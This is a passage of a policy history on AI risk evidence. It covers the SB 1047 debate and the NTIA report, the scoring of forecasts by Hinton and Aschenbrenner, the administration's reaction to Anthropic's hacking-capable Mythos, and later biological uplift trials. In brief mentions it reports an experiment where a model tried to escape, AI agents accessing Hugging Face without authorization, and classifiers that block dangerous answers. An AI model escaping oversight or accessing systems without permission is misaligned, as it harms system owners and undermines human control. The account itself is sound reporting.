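On 30 July the government published NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to determine definitely whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule them out for the future. The report's executive summary mentions neither RAND nor OpenAI's study. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option of doing so for certain classes of model.

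NTIA wanted the government to build its own expertise, support research into the models' abilities and set thresholds for action. It also recommended measuring how long open models take to match the best closed ones. If that takes a year, officials who see a dangerous ability in a closed model have about a year to respond before anyone can download a model with the same ability. NTIA also said the government should encourage standards for powerful models, open or closed, and if appropriate compel developers to submit to audits and disclose information. Anyone who cited the report only as an argument against regulation left out that recommendation.

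### Lofgren's letter to Wiener

SB 1047, a California bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, publish their safety plans, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The bill would also have exposed developers to liability, required companies that rent out computing power to check customers who might be training such models, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

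Zoe Lofgren, who represented part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced the bill, on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported regulating AI against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones, such as discrimination and misinformation. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties or created harmful weapons.

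Lofgren cited a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which concluded that most of the analyses it reviewed were incomplete. That conclusion supports her statement that evidence was scarce, but it gives much weaker support to the broader reading that advanced models were not dangerous. She did not cite the RAND and OpenAI experiments, which the paper mentions in a footnote.

Lofgren used the NTIA report less carefully. She accepted that the dangers of open models might justify SB 1047's precautions, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise", and cited NTIA in support. She reported its recommendation correctly, including the words "at this time" and the advice to monitor the risks. But NTIA had found the evidence insufficient to decide the question either way. She also didn't mention that NTIA had suggested mandatory audits and disclosures, although the bill included similar duties.

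Besides the lack of evidence about weapons, Lofgren objected that the bill relied on testing standards that did not yet exist, that liability would stop companies from releasing open models, and that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. She also feared that companies would leave California. She did not say that any particular advocate had misled her, so her letter does not show that anyone had lost her trust by exaggerating.

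### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered on 11 August. He wrote that the bill addressed tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down power grids or banks, and not science fiction. His evidence about biological weapons was mainly expert opinion. He cited the Bloomberg feature that had described the test tubes at the White House, and quoted an expert tester who thought the tools had gone from useless to quite good within a year. He also reported that Esvelt, the MIT geneticist behind the classroom exercise, expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

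This answered part of Lofgren's objection. SB 1047 mainly concerned future models, so the speed of progress mattered, and tests of 2023 models could not settle how dangerous later ones would be. An expert who had questioned successive models was well placed to judge whether their answers were improving.

Lofgren had asked for scientific evidence, and Wiener called the evidence substantial but cited no controlled comparison. He cited OpenAI's 2023 account of GPT-4 but did not mention the experiment OpenAI had published in January 2024. Better answers from a chatbot are not in themselves evidence of uplift. Wiener also did not discuss the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that Lofgren had cited.

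Wiener could have argued that if there was little evidence about new models, the bill's testing requirement would help to provide it. RAND's own advice to monitor new models supported this argument. He came close to making it when he wrote that the bill would require the largest developers to carry out tests they had already promised, but he did not present the tests as a way to get the missing evidence.

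Wiener's answer about standards was stronger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published detailed draft guidance on dangerous uses of AI, and he wrote that legislators would never pass a law if they insisted on waiting for completely clear standards. He also corrected Lofgren's account of the shutdown requirement, saying that it applied only to models still in the developer's possession. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had disputed that reading on 2 August, arguing that the exemption for models outside the developer's control covered only modified copies.

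Some of the bill's supporters were more precise about which models concerned them. On the day Lofgren wrote her letter, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and their colleagues warned in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) of "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI" if companies developed it without enough care and oversight. This was a conditional forecast about future models, so it could have been correct even if Lofgren was right about the present evidence.

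### From "little evidence" to "entirely theoretical"

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that they acknowledged it was somewhat unusual for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes them as saying that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". The quoted passages discuss the immaturity of the science and the burden on developers, and do not mention any experiment.

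Wiener told the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) that California had to "get ahead of the foreseeable risks" of rapidly advancing AI because Congress had passed so little technology legislation. Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, co-sponsored the bill. Its vice president, Gandhi, expressed surprise in *Setting the Record Straight* that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state.

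Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly, which had just amended the bill. Anna Eshoo represented a neighbouring part of Silicon Valley. They welcomed the new public reporting requirements, but still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They argued that Wiener's bill would have little effect because Californians could still download models released in other states.

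Lofgren and Eshoo did not cite OpenAI's study, although its conclusion about laboratory access and expertise would have supported them. A government can both control equipment and require tests, so their argument does not show that testing models is unnecessary. Wiener had already told Lofgren that the bill would apply to any developer that did business in California, wherever it built its models, which answers much of the objection about other states.

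In a footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They cited a 2023 paper, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", whose title was more cautious than their summary. The paper did not measure whether a chatbot helps anyone make a weapon.

The boldest denials came from trade associations and think tanks. On 27 August eight organisations, including the technology trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, wrote to Newsom in a letter published as R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, and it is a fair reason to give priority to harms that are already happening.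 But it doesn't answer a forecast about later models, because a lack of past cases doesn't rule out future ones.

The coalition also cited a press release saying that research had found that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore "pose no existential threat to humanity". Whether a model can learn on its own has little to do with the harm the coalition was discussing, which was people using models to make weapons. A model that cannot learn can still teach, as a textbook does. The coalition used this research to write "no existential threat" when it could have cited two controlled experiments on this misuse, both of which would have supported a more modest claim.

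The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* accused legislators of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". That description doesn't fit the professors' warning about the next generation of AI systems or NTIA's decision to keep the option of restricting open weights.

Business groups often cited politicians as authorities. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported Lofgren's first letter within two days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the same letter in its request for a veto, along with a statement by Ro Khanna, another of the eight House Democrats. The R Street coalition quoted the eight members' letter. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members before their vote, quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".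 The business groups did not need to trace Lofgren's citation to Kapoor and colleagues' paper, or to the RAND and OpenAI experiments in that paper's footnote.

### The veto message

The bill passed both chambers easily, but Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. His message doesn't mention an uplift study, cite any other research, or mention biological weapons, though it refers to catastrophic harm and national security.

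Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings or to make critical decisions.

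Biosecurity researchers had made a similar argument for more precaution. In March the Johns Hopkins centre had pointed out that Evo, a model that designs DNA and proteins, was too small to meet the definition in President Biden's executive order. The centre wanted the government to consider such models as well as large chatbots. Newsom made a similar point when he rejected a bill that covered large models. A gap in a law is usually a reason to extend it, though his point about false security would explain why he preferred no law to this one.

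He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A California law might well be justified, he wrote, but it had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

That demand and some of his wording resemble Lofgren's. He praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had used in her letter to Wiener. His staff may have taken it from her or from the members' letter to him, although both politicians could have found it elsewhere. If it came from her, it is the clearest trace of the scientific dispute in the veto message. Lofgren repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", and argued that Congress should deal with the matter.

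Newsom also asked for "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, presumably meaning evidence of how those capabilities change over time. RAND and OpenAI had each tested models from a single period, so their null results could not provide this, and neither could Wiener's quotations from experts. Running the same tests on successive models would have come much closer.

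### How much the studies mattered

If the null results had been central to the campaign against SB 1047, the bill's opponents would probably have cited them in letters to the people deciding on it. The table lists the main objections in six of the documents and any research they cite on how dangerous the models are.

| Document | Main objections | Research on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Burden on start-ups, criminal penalties, liability, vagueness, shutdown duty, open models, interstate commerce | None on uplift |
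| House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | Immature standards, neglect of present harms, open models, shutdown duty, risk to the economy | Kapoor and colleagues; NTIA |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Immature standards, open models, competition, role of Congress | A paper on emergent abilities |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | Liability, customer checks, shutdown duty, vagueness, size threshold | None |
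| R Street and others, 27 August | Regulation of development instead of misuse, compliance costs, unclear scope | A press release on whether models learn independently |
| Newsom, 29 September | Size threshold, no account of how people use a model, need for evidence | None |

None of the six cites RAND or OpenAI's experiment directly. ITIF did, but in an article about regulation in general, published months before the veto. The studies could still have influenced people who did not cite them, by making it respectable to say that evidence was scarce. Lofgren's letter is the best example of this possible influence.

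Liability and the effect on open models were prominent objections in the opponents' letters, and neither depends on the size of the uplift. The California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to making an engine designer pay for harm caused by any car that someone later built around the engine. It gave the example of a third party who trains a model on dangerous material that the original developer had left out. That example assumes that a modified model could be dangerous, although the chamber elsewhere called such risks "speculative". After the bill was amended, the chamber wrote to Newsom on 6 September, repeating its objections to liability, customer checks and the shutdown requirement, but also agreeing that efforts to promote AI safety were critical (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024).

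Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also opposed the bill because of its effect on open models. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable after someone else modified it. He also said that Mozilla supported regulating AI.

Wiener had set the size threshold at $100 million to exempt small companies. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that start-ups would soon cross it. The firm counted three existing models above one of the bill's limits on computing power, up from none 16 months earlier. Newsom and the California Chamber of Commerce worried instead that dangerous models would fall below the threshold. The disagreement was about which future models would be dangerous, so no study of GPT-4's effect on novices could have settled it.

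The influence of lobbying is harder to assess, because a governor doesn't have to mention it in a veto message. Newsom did begin his by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, publicly thanked him for choosing economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call. The objections about liability and open source may have influenced Newsom privately, but his message doesn't mention them. The reasons he gave were the size threshold, the lack of attention to how people use models, and the need for evidence.

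The legislature's vote is another reason not to give the studies too much weight, since its members passed the bill by wide margins after three letters from members of Congress had questioned its basis. Newsom was not hostile to AI regulation in general, and he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's backers Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, calls the decision a setback for responsible AI development.

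The studies probably mattered mainly because they found no large effect. If either had shown that chatbots greatly improved people's plans, Lofgren could hardly have written that there was little scientific evidence, and Wiener would have had stronger evidence to send her than a magazine feature. The objections to liability and the size threshold would have remained, but Newsom would have found it harder to ask for empirical evidence without discussing the existing evidence.

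## 2023–2026: Forecasts of rapid capability jumps and the charge of false alarm

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for evidence of how AI capabilities change over time. Supporters of regulation had mostly relied on forecasts. Some of these had dates and a few had probabilities, so anyone can now compare them with what has happened so far.

### Hinton's five to 20 years

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning that machines might become more intelligent than people. The LessWrong post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes him telling CBS that March that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less". Improve the News' *Geoffrey Hinton* dates his best-known estimate, "5 to 20 years", to 3 May. Later that month he told a radio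 interviewer that AI with greater general intelligence than a person was "maybe only five years away", according to KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023).

He also said how unsure he was. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he gave the range of five to 20 years but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. Analytics India Magazine reported that in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, he put the probability that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5. That leaves an equal chance that it will take longer or never happen. People who quoted only "five to 20 years" made him sound much more confident than he was.

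In April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told CBS that superintelligence could arrive in four to 19 years. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* called this a significant acceleration, but his range had not moved closer. It ran from 2028 to 2043 in 2023 and from 2029 to 2044 in the new interview. He did shorten his forecast when he told CBS there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, since in Oxford he had given only even odds for 20 years.

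### Aschenbrenner and Gladstone

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that better methods were adding a similar gain, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold a year, or ten thousandfold over four years. A comparable increase had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

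Amodei had also inferred what a model can do from the resources used to train it. The first half of Aschenbrenner's argument is a measurable trend, but "preschooler" and "high-school student" are analogies, which can't be extrapolated like a graph to predict the next jump. The later steps of the argument also depend on the earlier ones. Aschenbrenner had an interest in being believed too, since he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

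In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, published *Defense in Depth*, a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat" to humanity, but gave no date or probability. It recommended making it illegal to train models above a set amount of computing power, and urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views, but headlines attributed it to the State Department, which made the notice easy to miss.

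Gladstone had also asked staff at AI companies how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to CNN's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* (2024), and Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. The year passed without such an incident, but this is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates, which implied an 80% to 96% chance of that outcome. Even if the risk had been 20% every year, there would still be a one in three chance of five years in a row without an incident.

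### "Half of AI researchers"

The most widely repeated number of the period came from a survey. In their March 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. They asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

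The survey was by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2022 it contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. It asked only some of those 738 the question behind the claim, which was how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traced the claim to its source in April 2023 and found that 162 people had answered that question. Their median answer was 10%, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people.

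Harris and Raskin had also dropped the second half of the question, about permanent disempowerment. People might survive that, and nobody knows how many respondents had it in mind rather than extinction. In the same month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that over 700 researchers had taken the survey and that half of "those surveyed" gave the 10% figure. They kept the words about disempowerment, but readers would have concluded that more than 350 people had given that answer.

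AI Impacts asked other respondents a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind, and their median answer was 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the narrower question should have had a lower median, not a higher one. Either the wording swayed people or the gap between the two small groups arose by chance, and neither explanation suggests that the respondents held precise estimates.

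The claim was still more accurate than its sample gave reason to expect. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a larger survey for AI Impacts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. After that, advocates could have said that between a third and a half of the researchers who answered saw such a risk. That statement is nearly as alarming, and it would have held up if anyone had checked the source.

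Expert opinion was unsettled. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and only a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 was of something less demanding, but he still expected much faster progress than the typical researcher did.

### The charge of crying wolf

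By the end of 2024, the models of 2023 had been in public use for more than a year without causing a catastrophe. Techdirt's *2024*, a critic's review of the year, argued that alarm about AI had gone too far in 2023 and then backfired. It gave SB 1047 as one of its "cautionary tales". At the New York Times' DealBook Summit that December, the columnist Kevin Roose told a panel there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

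Roose was claiming that advocates had lost credibility with listeners, but he offered no measurement of this. Others used the phrase to accuse advocates of making specific predictions that failed. Soon after the summit, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tested that accusation in an essay. The writer first looked up several examples of it, including a Forbes article, and found that none cited a failed prediction. They then asked on Twitter for any specific forecast about AI catastrophe that events had already disproved.

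The writer acknowledged the weakness of this method. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers already agreed with them. A hostile audience would have searched harder. The writer also admitted to setting a high bar, since a forecast had to be both specific and already wrong. Nothing submitted met it, but the replies did include several lesser complaints:

- The Future Society, a policy organisation, had in 2023 classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as capable of posing an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Llama 2 had probably already passed the lower figure. The writer called this threshold a mistake, though not a prediction.
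- StopAI, a protest group, had reportedly claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not verify this, but thought it the most straightforward case of crying wolf.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had repeatedly declined to give dates. The writer could see why people distrusted a warning that its author could postpone for ever.
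- OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019. The writer pointed out that the company's concern then was misinformation and similar misuse, and not the end of the world.

The search was for forecasts, so it missed a kind of overstatement that had already done damage. Many of the weakest claims of 2023 were about models that already existed, such as Tristan Harris's account to senators of what Llama 2 could do, or the headlines about the MIT classroom exercise. In an audit published more than a year earlier, 1a3orn had found unsupported claims by reading footnotes. That method was more likely to succeed than an appeal on social media, because people rarely remember the exact wording of a forecast they disliked.

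The writer's most useful point was that proposing a precaution is different from predicting a disaster. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models but did not predict a catastrophe without one. A reply on the Forum quoted a parody of the critics in which they see no wolves and so object to having a boy watch the sheep. By this reasoning, the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 did not show that Gladstone's proposed limits on training were mistaken.

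But the case for a precaution still depends on the odds, because the probability of the harm multiplied by its size has to exceed the burden of acting. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if a wolf attack is 100 times worse than a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth raising to prevent one attack. Anyone who proposes a burdensome rule is therefore claiming that the risk is above some minimum, and critics can ask for evidence of that even though no event has refuted it. The Future Society's lower threshold does badly on this test, because it covered models that people were already using without any sign of the danger.

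Grace's arithmetic also depends on the villagers continuing to come. If each false alarm made them 5% less likely to respond to the next one, the chance of a response after 99 false alarms would be below 1%. How many warnings an advocate can usefully give depends on how quickly listeners lose patience, which was the subject of Roose's remark.

In the discussion under the essay, even people trying to correct an exaggeration found it hard to report the conditions of an experiment accurately. One reader complained that a popular Twitter account had implied that researchers caught a model trying to escape "in the wild". Another looked up the post, found that it had not said so, and thought the complaint was more misleading than the post. A third replied that the post had still not mentioned that the researchers deliberately set up the conflict that led to the model's behaviour.

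The writer set a test for their own side. They wrote that it will be fair to say the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it less impressive than they had expected from its name. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to 9 August, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced it in full.

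Sacks described the failed prediction as a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". He said that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, that models were specialising, and that people still had to set their goals and check their work. He did not deny that models were improving quickly, and he said the situation could change.

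This was largely right as a description of that month. No company had a runaway lead, and anyone who had expected one by then was wrong. But the dates in the forecasts that advocates had relied on had not yet arrived. Hinton's range began in 2028, and Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers by 2027 and self-improvement after that. Similar scores also don't show how fast capabilities are improving, since companies can stay close together while all of them accelerate.

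METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the speed of progress more directly. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Although GPT-5 was seen as disappointing, it could handle tasks about 60 times as long as GPT-4 could. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, a small change compared with a 60-fold increase.

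Other officials went further than Sacks. The post *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, as writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Krishnan did not say how soon he meant by "imminent", and two and a half years after GPT-4, nobody could have proved that AGI would not arrive by 2027 or 2028.

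Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would come to believe AI progress was slowing, and blamed OpenAI for using the name GPT-5 for a modest release. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* reported that Washington was already deciding that AGI was no longer a worry. If so, OpenAI's choice of name affected officials' view of the risk more than any forecast did.

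Advocates gave critics their next opening with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI surpasses people within a few years and may then kill them. It had drawn the attention of Vice President JD Vance. When one of its creators pushed back the date, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but naming the scenario after a year made the revision look like a retraction. Krishnan was already sceptical, so his anger is weak evidence that the scenario lost its creators an ally.

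In November 2025 Sacks blamed hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The following January he warned that the United States could lose the AI race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). By then he was arguing about his opponents' motives and the effects of their views, neither of which bears on whether the forecasts were right.

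### The administration changes course

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of companies access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described how far officials had moved on AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, and in February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In May 2026 Trump's officials were discussing a formal government review of new models, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access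 to their models.

In late May, Trump abruptly postponed signing an executive order on AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials had wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

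The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called this a fundamental change from a hands-off approach.

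Within about two weeks, the government went beyond the voluntary scheme. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down Mythos and another model, Fable. Axios judged in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that this effectively created a licensing regime that might eventually cover other developers.

The episode supports the advocates' general warning that models could become dangerous quickly, and Wiener had named cyberattacks among the dangers when he defended SB 1047. It gives less support to their specific forecasts. Officials reacted to a model that already existed, and they were worried about its hacking skill, which they could test. The June order includes no test for help with biological weapons, the danger that had dominated the debate in 2023. That summer, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses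 against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reported that a revised policy on screening buyers of genetic components, which Trump had wanted by August 2025, was still missing. It also reported that officials were taking more interest in biological risks.

Personnel changes may partly explain the shift. Axios reported that Sacks had stepped back from daily work and that Krishnan was about to leave, so the people most committed to the slowdown story had less influence by June. Platformer also mentioned a public backlash against data centres, which was reducing the administration's support among its own voters.

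The administration did not come to support regulation either. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Meanwhile the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies after many AI agents accessed the software platform Hugging Face without authorization in July.

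On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". For now the new term covers the same technology as the old one, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, so the order does not bring Hinton's forecast any closer to coming true.

### Scoring the forecasts

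The table gives each forecast's status as of October 2026. "Open" means the forecast's date has not arrived, and "untestable" means no event could show the forecast to be right or wrong, usually because it has no date or too low a probability. The table omits Amodei's forecast about biology, whose date has passed, because it depends on biological tests.

| Forecast | Wording or probability | Score |
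|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI overtakes people in five to 20 years | Open until 2043; the range begins in 2028 |
| Hinton, early 2024 | Probability of 0.5 within 20 years | Open until 2044 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2022 | Median 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control | Untestable; no date |
| Gladstone, March 2024 | Extinction-level threat "in the worst case" | Untestable; no date or probability |
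| AI company staff, quoted by Gladstone | 4% to 20% chance of global, irreversible effects in 2024 | Untestable; the event did not happen, but the estimates allowed for that |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Met for software tasks; too vague to score elsewhere |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "Strikingly plausible" that models do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
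| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Superintelligence by the end of the decade | Open |
| Krishnan, 2025 | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | Open, so the statement was premature |

None of these forecasts has clearly missed, partly because most had distant dates or no dates. Forecasts that nobody can check yet support neither advocates' claims to a good record nor critics' claims of failure.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 will be the first serious test. METR (2026) reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Mythos could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. If an AI researcher's work requires projects of about a month, or 160 working hours, the length of task that models can complete would have to double a little over three times. METR's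 figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would bring models to a month's work around January 2027. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days, which would delay this to around the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's date is therefore plausible on either trend, but the slower one leaves little margin.

Completing half of a set of well-defined software tasks is also easier than doing research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. The forecast that looked most extravagant in 2024 may come close to being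 right if progress continues at anything like that rate, but it will be the first of these forecasts to miss if agents keep producing work that researchers reject.

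## 2025–2026: What later biological tests and open models showed

Amodei's forecast about biology was for the period between July 2025 and July 2026. Shortly before that period began, Anthropic put its newest model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help amateurs obtain biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model would give such help.

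### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, after releasing every earlier model under the second or below. The third level is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. The company's policy requires the stricter safeguards unless it has determined that a model is far enough below that threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know whether Opus 4 needed them and might remove them if it did not. The safeguards included programs that read conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous answers, and more than 100 measures against theft of the model's weights.

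In one test, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

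This finding differs sharply from the null results of 2024, and Anthropic presented it as an update to RAND's experiment. But when a trial this small finds a large difference, the true difference is often smaller, because only large differences stand out in small groups. Anthropic called such written trials "imperfect proxies" and described the danger as unlikely but with severe consequences. It also said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

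The precaution mainly concerned people without specialist training. In the safety tests described in Opus 4's system card, Anthropic also had a biosecurity expert question the model for two days about new biological threats. The expert found that it gave some help but was about as capable as the previous model, and was unlikely to help specialists enough to cause substantial concern.

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as "High" capability in biology. The label means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could. It reasoned that each recent model had been only slightly more capable than the last, and that several such gains could together take a model past the threshold even if no single gain looked important.

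| OpenAI's test | ChatGPT agent's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
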